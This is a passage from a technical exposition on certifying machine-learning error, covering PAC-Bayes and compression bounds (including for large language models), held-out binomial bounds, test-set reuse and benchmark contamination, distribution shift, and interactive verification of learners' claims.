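P may be a distribution over functions or over a network's weights, but nobody may use the n examples to choose it. The learner may choose Q after seeing them. L_S(Q) and L_D(Q) are the average training error and average true error of functions drawn from Q, and D(Q‖P) is again the relative entropy. The left-hand side compares two error rates by the formula

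kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The certificate is the largest value of L_D(Q) that satisfies the inequality. Because the inequality holds for every Q at once, the learner can search for the Q with the lowest certificate. Researchers in this field call Q a "posterior", but the learner need not obtain it by Bayes' rule.

In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana used such a bound on networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended the approach to networks with up to 2.4 million parameters. They trained each network on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They then centred a normal distribution on its trained weights and adjusted the centre and widths to lower the bound. Their prior was another normal distribution, centred on the random initial weights.

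One of their networks has 471,000 parameters. Its distribution Q has an average training error of 0.028 and a relative entropy of 5,144. With δ = 0.025, the right-hand side of the inequality is (5,144 + 9.8)/55,000, or about 0.094, and the largest true error that satisfies it is 0.161. The simpler square-root formula quoted earlier would give about 0.24. The measured error on 10,000 test images was 0.034.

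The certificate applies to a *stochastic network*, which draws new weights from Q for each prediction. The network that Dziugaite and Roy started from had a lower test error, 0.018, but the bound doesn't cover it. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund study "single-draw" versions of the bound in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024). These versions cover one function drawn from Q instead of the average over Q.

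Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network of the same design on random labels. It fitted more than 99% of them but had a test error of about 0.5. Despite the low training error, the procedure for lowering the bound ended with a vacuous certificate and a relative entropy of 201,131, about 3.7 per example.

### How the prior decides the result

P must be fixed in advance. If a learner could set P equal to Q after training, the relative entropy would be zero, and the certificate would be close to the training error even for a network that had memorised random labels. Anyone who relies on a certificate has to check that the prior P did not depend on the examples used to compute the certificate.

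A learner may choose among several priors if the list is fixed in advance and the bound accounts for the choice. Dziugaite and Roy chose the width of their prior this way. Using the jth width on the list adds about 2·ln j + 0.5 to the numerator. For j = 370 this is about 12, which is small compared with 5,144.

The centre of the prior matters much more. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) compared priors centred on random weights with priors centred on weights learnt from part of the sample. They call a method *self-certified* if it uses all the data to produce both a predictor and a reasonably tight certificate. In their experiments, they used one part of the sample to learn the prior, the whole sample to learn Q, and only the part not used for the prior to compute the certificate. The table compares their results with those of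 Dziugaite and Roy. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Task | Centre of the prior | Certificate | Test error of the stochastic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in two groups, six networks | Random weights | 0.161 to 0.223 | 0.032 to 0.035 |
| Digits with random labels | Random weights | Vacuous | 0.503 |
| Ten digits, fully connected network | Random weights | 0.316 | 0.092 |
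| Ten digits, same design | Weights learnt from half the sample | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10, 15-layer network | Weights learnt from 70% of the sample | 0.167 | 0.148 |

For the fully connected network, changing the prior reduced the relative entropy per example from 0.138 to 0.001. It also produced a better network, because the penalty for moving away from a random prior had prevented the original network from learning much.

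But the network at the centre of the learnt prior already had a test error of 0.020, so the second stage of training barely improved it. The 30,000 examples in the certificate therefore served mainly to test a network trained on the other 30,000. A direct bound for a fixed function with the same error on 30,000 held-out examples would be about 0.023, lower than the certificate of 0.028. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) makes the same criticism of work on CIFAR-10, where the approach becomes equivalent to splitting the data, "with the added complexity of the PAC-Bayes framework". According to that paper, the best PAC-Bayes certificates for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from such a split.

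The certificates are useful for choosing training settings. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 networks with different settings on a tenth of the digit data and found that lower certificates went with lower test errors. They then chose settings by certificate, so they needed no validation examples. Strictly, the bound should also account for this search, but even 42 million combinations of settings would add only 0.0006 to the right-hand side of the inequality, which would raise the certificate of 0.028 to about 0.030.

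### Compression bounds and language models

A *compression bound* applies to a single function instead of a distribution. Someone first fixes a code that assigns a string of bits to each function, so that no string is the beginning of another. If h has a string of K bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

for every function h at once. The proof gives each function a share 2^(−K) of the tolerated failure probability, and the form of the code ensures that these shares add up to at most 1. The code therefore plays the part of the prior.

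With 55,000 examples, storing 471,000 parameters at 32 bits each gives a margin of nearly 10, which is useless. Compressing the same function to 5,000 bits reduces the margin to about 0.18. A short encoding is evidence of low true error only if the code was chosen before seeing the data, because a code designed afterwards could assign a single bit to any function.

The margin is easy to calculate for language model prompts. Suppose someone uses 200 examples to choose a prompt of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000. A code that treats all such prompts alike gives a margin of about 0.74 at 95% confidence. A code based on a language model fixed in advance gives a margin of about 0.33 if the model assigns each token of the chosen prompt a probability of about 0.14. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) makes the same point with PAC-Bayes bounds, which can be vacuous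 under an uninformative prior and tighter under one that captures the structure of the data.

The weights of a language model are much harder to encode. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues gave the first non-vacuous bounds for such models, including some with more than 800 million parameters. They combined two ways of restricting what training could change, so that the difference between the random starting weights and the final ones took few bits to describe. Because these bounds treat each document as one example, and a training set contains comparatively few documents, the models had to be compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

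In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues treated tokens instead of documents as the data points, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Because of this change, the bounds cover only the average loss when a new next token is drawn after each context in the training text, not the loss on new documents.

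"Non-vacuous" is a low standard for a bound on a language model's loss. Researchers usually measure this loss in bits per token, where a loss of b bits is equivalent to guessing among 2^b equally likely tokens. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) computes bounds from the number of internal features a model uses instead of its number of parameters.

| Model and number of calibration examples | Measured loss | Bound | Loss of a uniform guess |
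|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small, 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B, 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

GPT-2 Small's measured loss is about the same as that of guessing uniformly among 165 tokens. The better bound guarantees only that the loss is no worse than that of guessing uniformly among about 29,000 of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

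Researchers have since studied how such bounds change as models grow. Developers often train a language model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computing. If each parameter takes four bits to store, the code takes 0.2 bits per training token, so this part of the bound doesn't shrink as model and data grow together. *Requential Coding* (2026) gives a code whose length grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Its bounds are tighter than an idealised version of Finzi and colleagues' earlier four-bit bounds. They also become tighter with scale, and the trend implies that the generalization gap will eventually vanish.

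Other papers extend error bounds to more kinds of models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) covers trained networks without first compressing them or making them random. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models that learn from automatically checked answers.

### Mutual-information bounds

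The best prior for a PAC-Bayes bound depends on the source. Suppose a learner returns the distribution Q_S when its sample is S. The prior that makes the average relative entropy as small as possible is the average of Q_S over all samples from the source. With that prior, as Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, explain, the average relative entropy equals the *mutual information* I(S; A(S)), which measures how much the returned function reveals about the sample. For losses between 0 and 1, it gives the bound

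average of ( L_D(A(S)) − L_S(A(S)) ) ≤ √( I(S; A(S)) / 2n ).

This bound applies to the algorithm's average over samples, not to the function it returned from one sample. It also can't be computed from the sample and the algorithm alone, because the mutual information depends on the source.

The learner described earlier receives three labelled whole numbers from 1 to 10 and returns the smallest cut-off that fits them. If the target is the cut-off 7, the learner returns anything from 1 to 7 depending on the draws. The mutual information is about 1.81 and the bound is 0.55, while the actual average error is about 0.20. If the target is the cut-off 1, every label is 1 and the learner always returns the cut-off 1, so the mutual information, the bound and the error are all zero. The sample (8, 1), (9, 1), (10, 1) could occur with either target, so you can't tell from that sample alone which bound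 applies.

One workaround is to use the largest value the mutual information could have for any source. Here it can't exceed ln 11, or about 2.40, because there are only eleven cut-offs. The bound is then 0.63 for every target and no longer reflects how this learner behaves on this source. Simeone and Romano mention a more useful case, in which the mutual information grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n for suitable versions of stochastic gradient descent. Establishing that growth rate requires a proof about the algorithm, as a stability bound does.

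Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues regard it as the strength of these bounds that they depend on both the algorithm and the source, because this makes them informative in cases where bounds for a whole class fail. They also give a counterexample in which most bounds of this type fail but uniform stability succeeds. Gastpar and colleagues recommend bounds that depend on both, but note that some are hard to approximate numerically. Where researchers have approximated them closely, the result is a number much like a validation error, which does not show which property of the source or the algorithm made it low.

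### Experiments on generalization measures

A formula too loose to certify a network might still show which of two networks has the lower true error. Researchers call a formula used this way a *generalization measure*. In a 2020 survey, Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and tested whether over 40 measures ranked them correctly. Several measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some based on flatness did comparatively well.

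Later in 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a good average can hide complete failures. They changed one setting at a time and checked whether each measure moved in the same direction as the test error. Some measures did well on average, but no measure did better than chance in its worst case. Both studies used small image classifiers of that period and compared directions or rankings, not the distance between a bound and the true error.

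More recent experiments show that some measures respond to changes in training that hardly affect the test error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They calculated its *path norm*, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through the network. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the sample grew. With Adam, another common training method, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no steady trend. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the sample grew. The test error differed little between the three setups.

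The path norm can also keep changing after the network has fitted every training example. In one run with Adam, the network reached that point after about 114 passes through the data, but the path norm continued to rise. The weights were growing without much effect on the predictions.

A measure based on PAC-Bayes was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and the photographs in CIFAR-10, although the photographs are much harder to classify. Zhang and Louis also studied networks in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number does not change the output. They proved that two training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights grow in only one of them. Under a schedule that made the weights grow, the PAC-Bayes measure increased by orders of magnitude, but the test error did not change.

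Zhang and Louis compared these measures with a PAC-Bayes bound on functions instead of weights. The prior P is the distribution of functions that a network produces with random weights, and Q is P restricted to the functions that fit the sample. If a function drawn from P fits the sample with probability p, then D(Q‖P) = ln(1/p). The training error is zero, so the general inequality becomes

L_D(Q) ≤ 1 − exp( −( ln(1/p) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n ).

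For example, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the certificate is about 0.096 if p is e^(−1,000). If the labels are coin tosses and P gives every labelling the same probability, p is 2^(−10,000) and the certificate is 0.5004, almost exactly the true error of 0.5. In the experiments, this certificate ranked the three image collections correctly and fell with the error as the samples grew.

Zhang and Louis calculated p for this bound with an approximation based on infinitely wide networks, which leaves out how finite networks learn features. The bound also does not account for the training method, and it applies to a function drawn at random from Q rather than to the trained network. Some researchers argue that a measure should respond to the training method, because the method affects which function the network learns. Zhang and Louis agree that it should when the predictions change, and object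 only to large swings in the measure when the predictions hardly change.

### Failures of uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 theorem concerns the most favourable form of uniform convergence. In this form, the bound may ignore unlikely samples and has to cover only the functions the learner returns on the rest.

Their counterexample is a linear classifier. In a simplified version, each input combines a signal, which gives the label, with a long vector of random noise. The noise vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. The learner adds up its training examples, so it stores their noise along with the signal. Suppose a positive score means a correct prediction, the signal contributes 1, and a stored noise vector contributes 8. A training example then scores 9 and a new example scores about 1, so the classifier is correct on both.

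Reversing every noise vector in the training sample while keeping the signals gives each example a score of 1 − 8 = −7, so the same classifier gets all of them wrong. The reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original. A bound that excludes less than half of all samples, measured by probability, must therefore include at least one sample together with its reversal. It must cover a function with a true error near 0 and an error of 1 on a typical sample, so its value is close to 1.

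Even so, the training error is a good estimate here, because it is 0 and the learner's true error is close to 0. The theorem rules out one method of proof, but other methods may still show that the gap is small. Nagarajan and Kolter also found in experiments that some published bounds increased as the training set grew.

Bartlett and Long (2021) studied linear regression that fits the sample exactly with the smallest possible coefficients. They considered valid bounds that depend only on the fitted function, the number of examples and the failure probability, and that meet a mild condition on how they change with sample size. For some sources, every such bound stays above a fixed constant even though the learner's error approaches the lowest possible. The result does not cover leave-one-out estimates, because they use the examples themselves. Unlike the theorems of Gastpar and colleagues,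 neither theorem limits every estimator.

### Working certificates and the impossibility theorems

A certificate must be valid for every source, but it can be tight for only some of them. Certificates such as 0.028 beside a measured error of 0.020 are therefore consistent with the theorem that no formula based on the fitted function and the sample can be accurate for every learner and source.

The PAC-Bayes bound on functions can certify a low error for only a tiny fraction of labellings. With 10,000 different inputs and no training mistakes, a certificate of 0.1 or less requires p, the probability that a function drawn from the prior P produces the observed labelling, to be at least about 2^(−1,508). Each function gives the inputs only one labelling, so the probabilities of different labellings add up to at most 1. At most about 2^1,508 of the 2^10,000 possible labellings can therefore be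 probable enough, whatever the prior. For nearly all targets, a learner whose default function happens to be the target would have a true error of 0 but a certificate above 0.1.

Still, 2^1,508 labellings may include every one that matters in practice. The digit experiments suggest that a prior centred on random weights suits real labels to some extent, but the failure with random labels shows that it doesn't suit all labels. Random networks tend to compute simple functions, which may partly explain the success with digits if the real labels are also simple.

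Researchers disagree about whether to ask for *uniform tightness*, meaning a bound that is close to the true error for every learner and source it covers. Gastpar and colleagues want a bound to serve as a scientific theory that predicts how learners behave under many conditions and helps people design new learners. A validation set can give an accurate error estimate, but it doesn't explain why the learner succeeded. They would accept a bound that is tight only for some sources or algorithms if its authors said which.

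Zhang and Louis prefer to judge bounds by how they behave across data sets and training methods rather than by worst-case tightness. Simeone and Romano describe PAC-Bayes bounds as among the most effective theoretical tools for studying modern networks, and cite the non-vacuous results as evidence. Someone who needs a guarantee for one network can also reasonably ignore how loose the bound is for other networks.

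The two sides are partly judging bounds for different purposes. It is unreasonable to require a certificate to be tight for every labelling, since the counting argument shows that no prior can achieve this. A bound offered as an explanation can reasonably be held to a weaker requirement, that its authors say which sources the prior suits and give evidence that real tasks are among them. So far the evidence is mainly low certificates on particular data sets, and the lowest ones for image classifiers use priors already trained on part of the data.

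## Held-out data and outside verification

The impossibility theorems limit what anyone can calculate from a training sample. They don't cover labelled examples drawn after training, because by then the learner has fixed its function. An estimator received the same inputs for the matched and random learners, although the matched learner's function was perfect and the random learner's had a true error of about 0.3. Twenty fresh examples are enough to tell the two functions apart, because one with an error of 0.3 would almost never label all twenty correctly.

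### The exact binomial bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid margin for held-out data, but a loose one when mistakes are rare. The number of mistakes on n held-out examples has a binomial distribution, so we can calculate the bound exactly. If the function makes k mistakes, the upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i)·pⁱ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k.

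The left side is the probability that a function with true error p makes k mistakes or fewer. When k is 0, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, p is about 0.0030, so a function that makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples has a true error below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 3.9%. One mistake raises the exact bound to 0.47%, and ten raise it to 1.7%.

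The same calculation gives a rule for accepting or rejecting a function. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (2021) uses this rule to check programs with learned components. To certify an error of at most 1% from 1,000 examples, the rule allows up to four mistakes. With fewer than 299 examples it always rejects, because a function with an error of 1% would be too likely to get every example right.

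Certifying a very low error rate takes many labelled examples. Showing with 95% confidence that a function's error is at most one in a million requires n examples without a mistake, where (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be about 3.0 million. One mistake raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. A person who labels one example every ten seconds would need more than four working years to label the first 3.0 million. To be likely to pass, the function must also be much better than the standard it is meant to meet. A function whose true error is exactly one in a million gets through 3.0 million examples without a mistake only 5% of the time, compared with 74% for a function whose true error is one in ten million.

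Better analysis of the results can't reduce the required 3.0 million examples. With fewer, a function whose error is just above one in a million has more than a 5% chance of making no mistakes, and its results are then identical to those of a perfect function.

### A learner that tests itself

A learner can train on n − r of its n examples, test the resulting function on the other r, and return the function with a binomial bound on its error. The bound comes from one sample and a known algorithm, is valid for every source, and is tight when r is large. This seems to contradict the theorem that a learner can't both do well on a rich set of targets and have an error that is easy to estimate.

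The theorem still holds because the learner trains on only n − r of its n examples. It can therefore find fewer targets than a learner that uses all n, and the r held-out examples help estimate its error, just as spare examples made a parity learner's error easy to estimate.

Holding out examples can take away everything a learner could have learned from the full sample. The parity learner that favours an n-dimensional space of parities finds a favoured target with probability 0.61 when it trains on all n examples. If it sets ten aside, at least 1,024 favoured parities are consistent with the rest. If every favoured parity is equally likely to be the target, the learner now finds it with probability at most 1/1,024, and the ten held-out examples will almost certainly reveal that it failed.

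Most learners improve gradually and lose less accuracy when some examples are held out for testing. Suppose a learner's true error after m training examples is 100/m, and there are 10,000 examples to divide between training and testing.

| Examples held out | True error of the function | Typical upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0105 | 0.021 |
| 2,000 | 0.0125 | 0.017 |
| 5,000 | 0.0200 | 0.024 |

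Training on all 10,000 examples would give an error of 0.0100. Holding out 2,000 of them raises the error by 0.0025 but gives the lowest certificate in the table. The learner could retrain on all the examples after the test, but the certificate would still apply only to the function that was tested. Extending it to the retrained function requires a further assumption, such as loss stability.

When a class is large, testing a function takes far fewer examples than learning it. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, note that learning a class of VC dimension d to within an error of ε takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, even without noise. Certifying that error takes about 3/ε examples if the function makes no mistakes on them. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, learning takes on the order of a million examples and testing takes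 about 300. Setting aside part of the sample for testing therefore prevents learning mainly when the learner had barely enough examples to begin with.

### Repeated use of one test set

The binomial bound applies to a function fixed before anyone sees the test results. Testing many functions that were all fixed in advance widens the margin only modestly, as with a finite class. The guarantee no longer holds when earlier results on the test set influence the choice of the next function.

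In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes of random noise and a label chosen by coin toss. They kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign. A classifier that combined 500 such attributes had a held-out accuracy of about 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%.

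An attribute that passes this filter has an average correlation of about 0.015 with the held-out labels by chance. The sum of 500 such attributes favours the right label by about 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. The sum therefore has the right sign about 63% of the time on the held-out examples and half the time on new ones.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy that limits what the analyst learns from the held-out set. Their procedure compares each result with the one from the training set and reports the held-out value, with added noise, only if the two differ noticeably. According to Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, the best such methods need a number of examples that grows roughly as √k to answer k questions when each may depend on earlier answers, and this rate is essentially optimal. For questions fixed in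 advance, the number grows only as log k. Going from 100 questions to a million multiplies the number of examples needed by 100 when questions may depend on earlier answers, but only by three when they are fixed in advance.

Reusing test sets seems to do less damage in ordinary research than these worst cases allow. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, reports results on new test sets built for two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models kept nearly the same ranking. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they didn't.

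Commercial competition gives developers a stronger reason to select on test results. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Each variant received its own votes, but publishing only the best result is still selection. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above their true level.

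### Test items that leaked into training

A test item that appeared in the training data is no longer held out. If a model has memorised a fifth of the test items and has a true error of 0.30 on new ones, its measured error is 0.24. A larger test set with the same share of memorised items would give a more precise estimate, but it would still be too low. Such leakage is especially likely for language models, because their training data include much of the public web, where many benchmarks and their solutions appear.

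*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), by Shanchao Liang and colleagues, tested whether models had memorised tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks them to repair real bugs in software projects. They gave each model only the description of a bug, without the project's files, and asked which file needed changing. The best result was 76% on the benchmark's tasks and 53% on tasks from projects outside it. Memorised tasks would explain the gap, but the benchmark's projects are also well known, so a model could have learned their layout without seeing the solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, after finding that the leading models it tested could reproduce the original repair or other details for some tasks.

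The binomial bound requires the model to be fixed before the test data are drawn, and writing the test after training ensures this. Mislav Balunović and colleagues did this in *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on problems from mathematics competitions soon after each competition is held. They found strong signs that problems from the 2024 AIME competition had leaked into training data. However, this year's competition may be harder than last year's, which makes scores harder to compare across years.

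### A change in the data source

Held-out data measure a function's error on the source they came from. If users apply the function to a different source, its error can change by as much as the total variation distance between the two sources. Users could measure the new error with labelled data from the new source, but often only unlabelled inputs are available.

Suppose we know everything about the old source and the full distribution of inputs in the new one. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that we can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new source if and only if this information, together with our assumptions about how the two sources differ, determines the probability of each label given each input in the new source.

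One direction of the proof is immediate, because the label probabilities determine the accuracy. For the other direction, suppose two different sets of label probabilities remain possible. With two labels, consider the classifier that answers 1 wherever the first set gives label 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 0 elsewhere. Its accuracy is higher under the first set, and we can't tell from unlabelled inputs which set is right, so we can't determine its accuracy.

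Suppose a program diagnoses an illness in every patient who coughs. At the first clinic, half of the patients are ill, 90% of the ill patients cough, and 20% of the healthy ones do, so the program's error there is 0.15. At a second clinic, only 27% of patients cough, and nobody has confirmed any diagnoses yet.

| What stayed the same | Share of patients who are ill at the second clinic | Program's error |
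|---|---|---|
| How often ill and healthy patients cough | 10% | 0.19 |
| How often patients with and without a cough are ill | 30% | 0.13 |

Statisticians call the change in the first row *label shift* and the change in the second *covariate shift*. Assuming either one makes the error computable, but the unlabelled data are identical in the two cases. Garg and colleagues use a similar example with Gaussian inputs to show that no single method can be right for both.

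### Confidence and agreement in place of labels

Many models attach a confidence to each answer, and averaging these gives an estimate of accuracy without labels. The estimate is right if the model is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Checking calibration requires labels, and a model calibrated on one source may not be calibrated on another. Suppose the diagnostic program uses its accuracy at the first clinic as its confidence, 82% for patients who cough and 89% for the others. At the second clinic its average confidence is 87%, which implies an error of 0.13. This estimate is correct under covariate shift but wrong under label shift.

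Garg and colleagues observe that neural networks calibrated on one source are seldom calibrated on another, and propose a method that does not require calibration on the new source. It uses labelled examples from the old source to find a confidence threshold such that the share of examples below it equals the model's error. The estimated error on the new source is the share of its inputs below the same threshold. For a model with an error of 0.10 on the old source, the threshold is set so that 10% of the old examples fall below it. If 25% of the new inputs fall below it, the estimated error is 0.25. In tests on images and text, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It assumes that the same threshold works on both sources, and their theorem implies that it must fail for some changes between sources.

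The earlier limits also apply to a model's confidence, even when the source stays the same, because the learner calculates that confidence from the training sample. The three-bit parity learner would assign the same confidence to "second bit" whether the target was "second bit" or "first bit".

Agreement between models is another possible substitute. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random seeds. The networks in each pair disagreed on unlabelled inputs about as often as either was wrong. This follows if the collection of networks that training could produce is calibrated, so that when 80% of the networks answer 1 for a group of inputs, the correct label is 1 for 80% of those inputs. The correct label then behaves like the answer of one more network, as the target does in the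 Nishimori identity. If every network makes the same mistake, the pairs agree and their disagreement rate underestimates the error.

Comparing models from different developers can still overestimate their accuracy, because the models may share mistakes. If three models make independent mistakes on questions with two possible answers, are equally accurate and do better than chance, then any two of them agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², where a is their accuracy. An agreement rate of 82% therefore implies an accuracy of 90%. Now suppose all three are wrong together on a tenth of the questions and make independent mistakes on a tenth of the others. Any two then agree 83.8% of the time, which raises the estimated accuracy to 91%, but the shared mistakes have lowered the true accuracy to 81%.

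Language models share mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of many models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Agreement between models can still be informative if some labelled data show how much their mistakes overlap, but the overlap may change with the source of the data.

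### Checking an untrusted learner's claim

Fresh labels show how well a function performs, but not how well others in its class could perform. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who asks a million dollars for a model that is 80% accurate on the buyer's validation data. The price may be fair if no comparable model could do better, but poor value if a good one would reach 99%.

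Goldwasser and colleagues introduced *PAC verification* for this situation. A *prover*, such as the seller, offers a function and exchanges messages with a *verifier*, who has a smaller sample from the same source. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard model of learning. The protocol must meet two conditions for every source, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- With an honest prover, the verifier accepts a function h with L_D(h) ≤ L*(H) + ε, where L*(H) is the lowest error in the class.
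- With any prover, however dishonest or powerful, the verifier either rejects or returns a function that meets the same condition.

If we know that L*(H) is zero, a held-out test is enough. Otherwise the prover has to convince the verifier that no function in the class has much lower error than h. Goldwasser and colleagues found a short proof of this for cut-off functions. Suppose a source draws whole numbers from 1 to 10 with noisy labels. The prover claims that 20% of draws are numbers up to 3 with label 1, and another 20% are numbers from 8 upwards with label 0. A cut-off that labels any number up to 3 as 1 also labels every number from 8 upwards as 1, so it mislabels the whole second group. Any other cut-off mislabels the whole first group, so every cut-off has an error of at least 0.2. The verifier only has to check the two frequencies, and about 880 examples are enough to measure both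 to within 0.05.

For a line divided into d segments, each with its own cut-off, the proof consists of d such pairs of claims. The verifier only needs to detect whether the list as a whole is false, which a statistical test can do with roughly √d examples, whereas measuring every frequency separately would take a number proportional to d. The size of this reduction varies from class to class.

| Class | Examples to learn | Examples for the verifier | Error certified |
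|---|---|---|---|
| d segments, each with a cut-off | About d | About √d | 2·L*(H) + ε |
| Unions of d intervals | About d | About √d | L*(H) + ε |
| Unions of d separate boxes, in a fixed number of dimensions | About d | About d^(6/7) | L*(H) + ε |
| A specially built class of VC dimension about d | About d | At least about d | L*(H) + ε |

The table shows how the numbers grow with d, omitting logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. The first and last rows come from Goldwasser and colleagues. Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved the result for intervals, using about √d/ε^2.5 examples. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, reduced the number of examples to √d/ε² and added the result for boxes.

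Mutreja and Shafer also proved that for every class of VC dimension d, a verifier needs at least about √d/ε² examples. Suppose a source draws uniformly from d shattered inputs. In one case, every label is a fair coin toss, and the lowest error in the class is 0.5. In the other, each input has a preferred label that comes up with probability 1/2 + ε, and the lowest error is 0.5 − ε. If no input repeats, the two cases look the same. When an input does repeat, its two labels agree with probability 1/2 in the first case and 1/2 + 2ε² in the second, so telling the cases apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ repeated pairs. A sample of m examples contains about m²/(2d) such pairs, so m must be on the order of √d/ε².

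A dishonest prover can deceive a verifier that has too few examples. When the labels are biased, the prover behaves as though they were coin tosses, and the verifier accepts a function that ignores the bias. The lower limit on the verifier's number of examples therefore applies even if the honest prover knows the source completely. With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the verifier needs about 100,000 examples, while learning needs about 100 million.

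The verifier saves no examples with the last class in the table. Each function in this class labels exactly half of the inputs 0. If every true label is 1, the best function is the one that labels the least common inputs 0. To find it, the verifier has to learn which inputs are common, which takes about d examples when there are about d² inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this limit for protocols in which the verifier must return a function from the class.

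A verifier may also lack a kind of access that the learner had. One broad class of Boolean functions is thought to be computationally hard to learn from random examples alone, but a prover who can ask for the label of any chosen input can learn it efficiently. In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier sends the prover a list of inputs to look up and hides among them some whose labels it already knows. If the verifier knew the labels of one in ten inputs, a prover who gave 50 false answers would escape detection about 0.5% of the time. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops general tools for such protocols and applies them to further classes of Boolean functions.

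Engineers often use algorithms that have no guarantee of coming close to L*(H). Mutreja and Shafer therefore define a version in which the verifier compares h with the average error of a stated algorithm. Ngo and Kim remove the conversation between prover and verifier. Their prover runs an algorithm that asks k statistical questions about the source, each depending on earlier answers, and publishes the answers with the result. Because the questions are then fixed, a user can check all the answers on a single new sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, checking a million answers to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 88,000 examples. The user's source may differ from the prover's, since the check succeeds only if the published answers are also accurate on the user's source. Success confirms that the algorithm could have produced the result on that source, so the guarantee is no stronger than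 the algorithm's own.

These protocols need a cooperative prover, or at least a published training record. *Refereed Learning* (2025) points out that much of this work verifies the execution of a specific algorithm, but someone may need to evaluate an opaque model without knowing how it was trained.

### Learners that test their own assumptions

Many learning algorithms come with a proof that they nearly reach L*(H) if the inputs have a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. A user can't rely on the proof without knowing whether the inputs meet this condition, and checking it directly is usually impractical. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, note that testing whether n binary inputs are uniformly distributed, to within a small total variation distance, takes on the order of 2^(n/2) examples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 inputs. No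 finite sample is enough to test for a Gaussian in this way, because samples drawn from a long fixed list of Gaussian points look Gaussian until a point repeats.

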